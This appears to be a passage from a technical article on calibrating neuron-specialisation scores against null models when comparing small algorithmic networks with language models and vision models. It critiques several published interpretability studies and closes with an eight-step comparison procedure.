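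When networks have different numbers of layers, researchers must also choose which layers to match. They can match them by relative depth, for example by pairing layer 2 of 4 with layer 16 of 32, since both are halfway through. But in a plain ReLU network, the cosine between unrelated inputs is 0.32 at layer 2 and 0.92 at layer 16, because it depends on how many layers the signal has passed through, not on how many remain. The variation in activity size depends instead on the ratio of depth to width.

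Relative depth does determine the baseline in one of the cases above, where a transformer with $L$ layers scales its attention outputs by $1/\sqrt L$. The factor $(1+1/L)^\ell$ in the formula for token similarity is then approximately $e^{\ell/L}$, which depends only on the fraction of layers passed. Even in this case, two layers with equal baselines could have learned different functions during training. Matching by relative depth is therefore only a convention, and a conclusion that depends on it should also hold when layers are matched by absolute depth or when the two networks' full curves of score minus baseline are compared.

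## Comparing small algorithmic networks with large language models

Besides width and depth, a modular-addition network and a language model differ in what researchers know about their features, how many of their possible inputs researchers can test, and how many tasks they perform. Each of these differences changes the null model, so correcting a score for width and depth alone does not make the two networks comparable.

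### Differences other than size

| | Modular addition with $p = 113$ | Large language model | Consequence for the null model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate features | 56 frequencies, known in advance | Any concept that someone can name | It must include the search for a concept |
| Inputs | All 12,769 pairs of numbers | A sample of text | Only the language model's score has sampling error |
| Tasks | One | Many | A neuron may be selective for something nobody tested |
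| Training runs | Cheap to repeat | Usually one | Retraining on shuffled labels is practical only for the small network |

A measure of specialisation can miss a specialised neuron if researchers do not know the features in advance. If a neuron's weights over the 113 possible values of one number form a wave of a single frequency, the inverse participation ratio (IPR) of the weights themselves is $1.5/113 = 0.013$, half the baseline value of 0.026 for random weights. After a Fourier transform, with the sine and cosine of each frequency counted together, the IPR is 1. Researchers know that this is the right transform for modular addition, but they have no equivalent for a language model, where a low IPR may mean that a neuron is unspecialised or that they are using the wrong coordinates.

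The best-fitting feature also fits better by chance when there are more candidates. If a neuron has no real preference and its z-scores for the candidates are independent and Gaussian, the highest score averages 2.3 for 56 frequencies, 3.3 for the 1,197 concepts in *Network Dissection*, and 4.4 for 100,000 concepts. Researchers often look at the passages that activate a neuron most and then think of a concept that fits, so the candidates can't be counted.

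The null model therefore has to repeat the search for a concept. This means taking a random direction, or a neuron from a re-randomised network, and collecting the passages that activate it most. The same person or language model that labelled the real neuron then names the concept that best fits these passages, and that concept is scored on new text in the same way. Using the average score of a randomly chosen concept instead would leave out the search and make the baseline too low.

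Testing every input removes sampling error, but it can make an ordinary label shuffle misleading. Suppose a neuron in the modular-addition network responds only to the first number, $a$. Each of the 113 answers occurs exactly once with each value of $a$, so the neuron's mean response is the same for every answer, and the answer explains none of its variance. Freely shuffling the answers breaks this balance and gives a baseline of $112/12{,}768 = 0.009$, so the neuron appears to be about seven standard deviations below chance. Permuting the values of the second number before adding keeps the balance and gives the correct baseline of 0.

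Studying rare concepts in a language model requires a large sample of text. A concept that occurs once in 100,000 tokens appears about 100 times in 10 million. Dravid and colleagues matched neurons between the language models Pythia-6.9b and OPT-6.7b, using samples of between 1,000 and 100 million tokens. The set of matched neurons became more stable as the sample grew, and they chose 10 million tokens to balance stability against the amount of computation.

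### Four ways to calibrate a score

Let $s$ be a score, $b$ its baseline value, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of its null distribution, and $s_{\max}$ the highest possible score. The four common ways to combine these quantities can rank the same two neurons differently.

In an invented example, a neuron in a modular-addition network has an IPR of 0.5 over 56 frequencies, and a neuron in a language model has an IPR of 0.05 over its 4,096 input weights. For random Gaussian weights, the baseline for the language-model neuron is $3/4{,}098 = 0.0007$, with a standard deviation of 0.000019. The baseline for the modular-addition neuron has a slightly different formula, because each frequency combines a sine and a cosine. With $K$ frequencies it is $2/(K+1)$, which here is $2/57 = 0.035$, with a standard deviation of 0.0044.

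| Calibration | Formula | Modular-addition neuron | Language-model neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | $s - b$ | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Ratio | $s/b$ | 14 | 68 |
| Chance-corrected | $(s-b)/(s_{\max}-b)$ | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Z-score | $(s-b)/\sigma$ | about 100 | about 2,600 |

The *difference* measures how far training has moved the score, in the score's own units. It suits comparisons where both networks have about the same baseline and maximum.

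The *ratio* is how many times more concentrated the weights are than random ones. Measured by the reciprocal of the IPR, the language-model neuron depends on about 20 weights, while a random one would depend on about 1,400. The modular-addition neuron depends on two frequencies, while a random one would depend on about 28. But no neuron in the small network could have a ratio above 28.5, even if it used only one frequency. The language-model neuron therefore has a higher ratio than any neuron in the small network could, although it is far from using a single coordinate.

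The *chance-corrected* score measures how far a neuron's purity is above chance, as a percentage of the distance between chance and the highest possible score. Jacob Cohen used the same formula in 1960 to measure agreement between two people who classify the same items. The modular-addition neuron scores far higher, at 48% compared with 5%.

The *z-score* measures how incompatible the score is with the null model. It is large for the language-model neuron partly because an average over thousands of random weights varies little. A z-score is useful for deciding whether an effect is real, but using it to compare the size of effects would favour the neuron with more weights. A p-value would not distinguish the two neurons, since both would score higher than every random draw.

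The size of a chance-corrected gap also depends on the scale of the score. On a logarithmic scale, $\log(s/b)/\log(s_{\max}/b)$, the modular-addition neuron scores 79% and the language-model neuron 59%. The order is the same, but the tenfold gap becomes a modest one, so it would be wrong to call the first neuron "ten times as specialised".

Some scores don't suit every calibration. Excess kurtosis has a baseline near zero, so dividing by it is meaningless. Its maximum is close to the length of the list, so almost any chance-corrected value is tiny if the list is long. When lower scores mean greater sparsity, $s_{\max}$ should be the value at the sparse end. For example, if a wide layer has a Treves–Rolls fraction of 0.10, a baseline of 0.32 and a sparse limit close to 0, its chance-corrected score is $(0.10 - 0.32)/(0 - 0.32) = 0.69$.

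### When guessing is not 50%

Calibration has already changed how one published comparison is interpreted. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine vision models. Participants saw images that excited a unit strongly and others that excited it weakly, then chose which of two new images would excite it more. They were right 83% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 80% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32. Random guessing would give 50%.

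Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the test for these two models but replaced the strongly exciting images with ones from the middle of the unit's range. These images give little information about what excites the unit, but participants were still right 60.0% of the time for the ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. They could often rule out one of the new images because it resembled the weakly exciting ones.

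Using these values as baselines, Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses, because ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above its baseline and the ResNet-50 only 23. However, the chance-corrected scores are both about 0.57. The reversal is also statistically uncertain, since the 3.4-point difference has a standard error of about 1.9 if each original score comes from about 2,500 independent answers.

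Whether to subtract this baseline depends on the claim. The 83% figure is a fair measure of how well people can predict a unit's behaviour from both sets of examples, because knowing what the unit ignores is also knowledge about it. Subtracting the baseline is appropriate for the narrower claim that people understand what excites the unit.

Colin and colleagues then designed a test without this problem. Participants see where an SAE latent is active in several images and click where they expect it to be active in a new one. Let $p$ be the percentile of the activity at the point they click, and $p_\mu$ the percentile of the image's mean activity. For a click above the mean, the score is

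$$0.5 + 0.5\cdot\frac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu},$$

which is the chance-corrected formula compressed into the range from 0.5 to 1. Clicks below the mean get between 0 and 0.5. The supervised ViT-B/16 had a median score of 86%, while four more recent models of similar size, trained without ordinary class labels, scored between 71% and 80%.

Colin and colleagues call 0.5 the chance level, but that is the score for clicking on a point of average activity, not for clicking at random. A random click is equally likely to hit any percentile, so its average score is $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$, where $p_\mu$ is the fraction of the image below the mean. This is 0.5 only if half of the image is below the mean. If a latent is active in such a small area that 90% of the image is below the mean, random clicks average 0.30. The test therefore puts latents with small active areas at a disadvantage. Models with such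 latents still scored higher, so that finding probably holds, but the models don't have exactly the same baseline. Scoring each image with clicks that people made on other images would give a better baseline, because it would also account for a tendency to click on the centre.

### A survey of 70 million vision units

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the choice between two images and applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. Let $q^+$ be the new image that excites the unit strongly and $q^-$ the one that excites it weakly. Let $S_+(q)$ and $S_-(q)$ be the average similarity of an image $q$ to the strongly and weakly exciting examples, according to a model of human perception. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

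$$\mathrm{logistic}\Big(\alpha\big[S_+(q^+) - S_-(q^+) - S_+(q^-) + S_-(q^-)\big]\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant fitted to human answers. A unit's score is the average over 20 pairs of images. These scores had a correlation of 0.80 with people's results for individual units and 0.98 for whole models.

The formula has the same weakness as the human test. If the strongly exciting examples contain no information, $S_+(q^+)$ and $S_+(q^-)$ cancel on average, leaving $S_-(q^-) - S_-(q^+)$. This difference is positive whenever the weakly exciting image looks like the other weakly exciting ones, so the score can be above 0.5 without any information about what the unit responds to.

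Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91 across models, and models that classified images more accurately tended to score lower. Within a network, the score fell over the first fifth of the layers, then rose steadily until it dropped in the last tenth. Layers that were wide relative to others of the same type in their network scored higher. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that widening a model, rather than adding layers, may make it more interpretable, but warn that other factors, such as depth, may explain the pattern.

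The evidence for an effect of width is weaker than it appears. Zimmermann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between relative width and score for convolutional and linear layers, but they computed it from the averages of only five groups of layers. Averaging hides the variation between individual layers, so this correlation does not show how well width predicts a single layer's score. For batch normalisation layers, the correlation was 0.41.

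The survey also lacks a baseline for each width and depth. Zimmermann and colleagues tracked one ResNet-50 through training, and it scored substantially above chance before training began. Its score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the data and then slowly declined. Some of the differences between layers could therefore exist in untrained networks too. Since the test needs no human participants, it could easily be run on untrained copies of the same models to check this.

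### Neurons shared between language models

Dravid and colleagues found that the number of shared neurons grows with model size, with an exponent of about 0.5 to 0.7. Their count has better controls than the survey. The growth disappeared in untrained networks, and also when they shuffled one trained model's activity across token positions, which left only about 20 to 100 pairs.

The finding that shared neurons become more selective in larger models has no equivalent control. The excess kurtosis of a neuron's cosines with the token vectors is compared only with that of other neurons in the same model. The trend was similar in the Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5 families of language models.

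If token vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the baseline for a layer of width $d$ would be

$$\frac{3d}{d+2} - 3 = -\frac{6}{d+2},$$

which is −0.008 for Pythia-160m and −0.001 for Pythia-6.9b. But real token vectors need not be evenly spread. Suppose that 1% of tokens have a cosine of 0.7 with some common direction, and that the rest are spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions. A neuron whose output weights have a cosine of 0.5 with that direction would have an excess kurtosis of about 65, even if the tokens had nothing meaningful in common. A uniformly random direction would almost never come that close to the common one, so one should also draw random directions with the covariance of the model's output weights.

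The other neurons in each model are a partial control. They make it unlikely that the token vectors give every neuron high kurtosis, but they don't rule out that matching tends to pick out selective neurons. A simple test would be to compute the kurtosis of the 20 to 100 pairs that still match in the shuffled control. If it is also high, and higher in larger models, this selection accounts for at least part of the trend.

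Dravid and colleagues ran a separate control for another trend, that shared neurons in larger models respond more to code and mathematics. For each kind of document, they divided its share of the 20 passages that activate each neuron most strongly by its share of all tokens. Three random samples of 1,000 other neurons showed no comparable shift with model size.

This measure is a ratio, and its maximum is higher for rarer kinds of document. Mathematics makes up 3.2% of the tokens, so a neuron that responded only to mathematics would score 32. Formal and scientific text makes up 46%, so a neuron that responded only to that would score at most 2.2. Scores can fairly be compared across model sizes within one category, but a higher score for mathematics than for formal and scientific text does not mean that neurons are more specialised in mathematics.

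The number of shared neurons does not always grow with model size. It showed no steady trend in DINOv3, a family of vision models. Dravid and colleagues suspect this is due to DINOv3's training method, which pushes intermediate activity to keep statistics from earlier in training.

We also cannot extend these curves down to small algorithmic networks, because the smallest models in the study have about 40,000 neurons, compared with 500 in Doshi and colleagues' modular-addition network. Two small networks can also use the same method without having any matching neurons, because they may learn different frequencies, and waves of different frequencies have a correlation of exactly zero over all possible inputs.

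### GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B

A post on the forum LessWrong, *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, compares GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, with Google's Gemma 2 9B. It uses existing SAEs for four layers of each model and 688 short texts on seven topics, such as mathematics, Python and everyday conversation. Most topics appear in three forms. For example, the same sum might be written in symbols ("8-3"), in words ("Eight minus three") or as a phrase ("Three less than eight").

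For each combination of topic and form, the author picked out "specialist" latents that were active mostly on those texts and measured their selectivity with Cohen's $d$, the difference between a latent's mean activity on the target texts and on texts about other topics, divided by the pooled standard deviation. The average was 5.11 for GPT-2 and 7.22 for Gemma, and the author concludes that Gemma's specialists are moderately more selective.

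A permutation test in the post showed that texts on the same topic have similar SAE activity in both models ($p < 0.0001$). The author also switched off specialists to see whether the model's answers changed, using random latents and specialists for other topics as a comparison. But the selectivity score itself has no null model, even though the author used the same texts to choose the specialists and to score them.

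Chance selection is unlikely to explain values this high. With about 34 texts in each combination, the best of 24,576 latents with Gaussian activity would have a $d$ of about 0.7 by chance. Both models probably have selective latents, but the activity of SAE latents is far from Gaussian, so one should measure the baseline.

The difference between the models is much harder to interpret. Suppose a specialist does not activate on any of about 590 contrast texts, and its activation on its 34 target texts has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$. Its $d$ is then about $4.3\,\mu/\tau$, so 5.11 corresponds to a $\mu/\tau$ of 1.2, and 7.22 to 1.7. The higher value could therefore come from latents that respond more evenly within their category, even if neither model's latents respond to anything outside it.

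The SAEs could also explain some of the differences. About 1% of GPT-2's latents were active on a typical text, compared with 7–38% of Gemma's, but L0 depends on how an SAE was designed and trained as well as on the model. Specialists are defined using the same activity threshold of 5.0 for both models, which Gemma's latents would pass more easily if their activations have a larger scale.

Calibration greatly changes how GPT-2 and Gemma compare on the post's measure of similarity between texts. In GPT-2, the average cosine was 0.503 for texts on the same topic and 0.137 for texts on different topics, a difference of 0.37. In Gemma, the values were 0.825 and 0.695, a difference of 0.13. With the cosine for different topics as the baseline, however, the chance-corrected scores are nearly equal, at 0.42 for GPT-2 and 0.43 for Gemma. This supports the post's view that Gemma's difference is smaller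 because its activity is denser, not because it is less organised by topic.

Even that result depends on which of the post's figures are used. Elsewhere the post gives cosines of 0.53 and 0.14 for GPT-2 and 0.93 and 0.80 for Gemma, which would put Gemma ahead by 0.65 to 0.45. When the baseline is close to the maximum, the denominator $s_{\max} - b$ is small, so modest changes in the raw values have a large effect on the normalised score.

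### A procedure for comparing networks

The following steps apply to two networks of any size, including a modular-addition network and a language model.

1. **State the claim and choose one score.** "These neurons are closer to representing a single feature" calls for a chance-corrected score, while "these neurons are more concentrated than chance would make them" calls for a ratio. Choosing the calibration after seeing the results makes it possible to get either answer.

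2. **Match the samples.** Use the same number of inputs per class where possible. For text, match the number of independent documents, because tokens from one document are not independent. If a small network's inputs can all be tested, draw random subsets of them to see how its score would vary in a sample as small as the language model's.

3. **Match the units.** Compare neurons with neurons, or latents with latents. If the score depends on the length of a list, draw random subsets of the larger layer with as many neurons as the smaller one. For SAEs, keep the number of latents and L0 the same, since Heap and colleagues' dictionaries grew with their models and made the effect of model size hard to isolate. Decide in advance whether to match layers by absolute or relative depth, and check whether the other choice changes the conclusion.

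4. **Fix the search.** Write down the list of candidate concepts, or the procedure for naming them, and the rule for choosing neurons. Choose concepts and neurons on one part of the data and score them on another.

5. **Choose null models that both networks allow.** Label shuffles, random rotations and re-randomised weights are practical for either. Retraining on shuffled labels is worth doing for the small network, but its result has no counterpart in a language model that nobody can afford to retrain.

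6. **Run every null model at every size and layer.** Repeat the whole search and all selection rules in each draw. At least 19 draws are necessary for a p-value of 0.05, and more for a reliable estimate of the spread, especially in deep, narrow networks. Where possible, also train several copies of the real network, because the difference between two trained networks may be no larger than the difference between two seeds.

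7. **Report the parts before the calibrated score.** For each network and layer, give the raw score, the baseline value, the standard deviation of the null distribution, the number of draws and the highest possible score. Readers can then calculate any of the four calibrations themselves.

8. **Include the uncertainty of the baseline.** The error in $b$ affects the calibrated score as much as the error in $s$ does when one takes a difference, and it can matter more in a ratio if $b$ is small. If the ranking changes within these errors, or between two calibrations that both fit the claim, the data do not show which network is more specialised.
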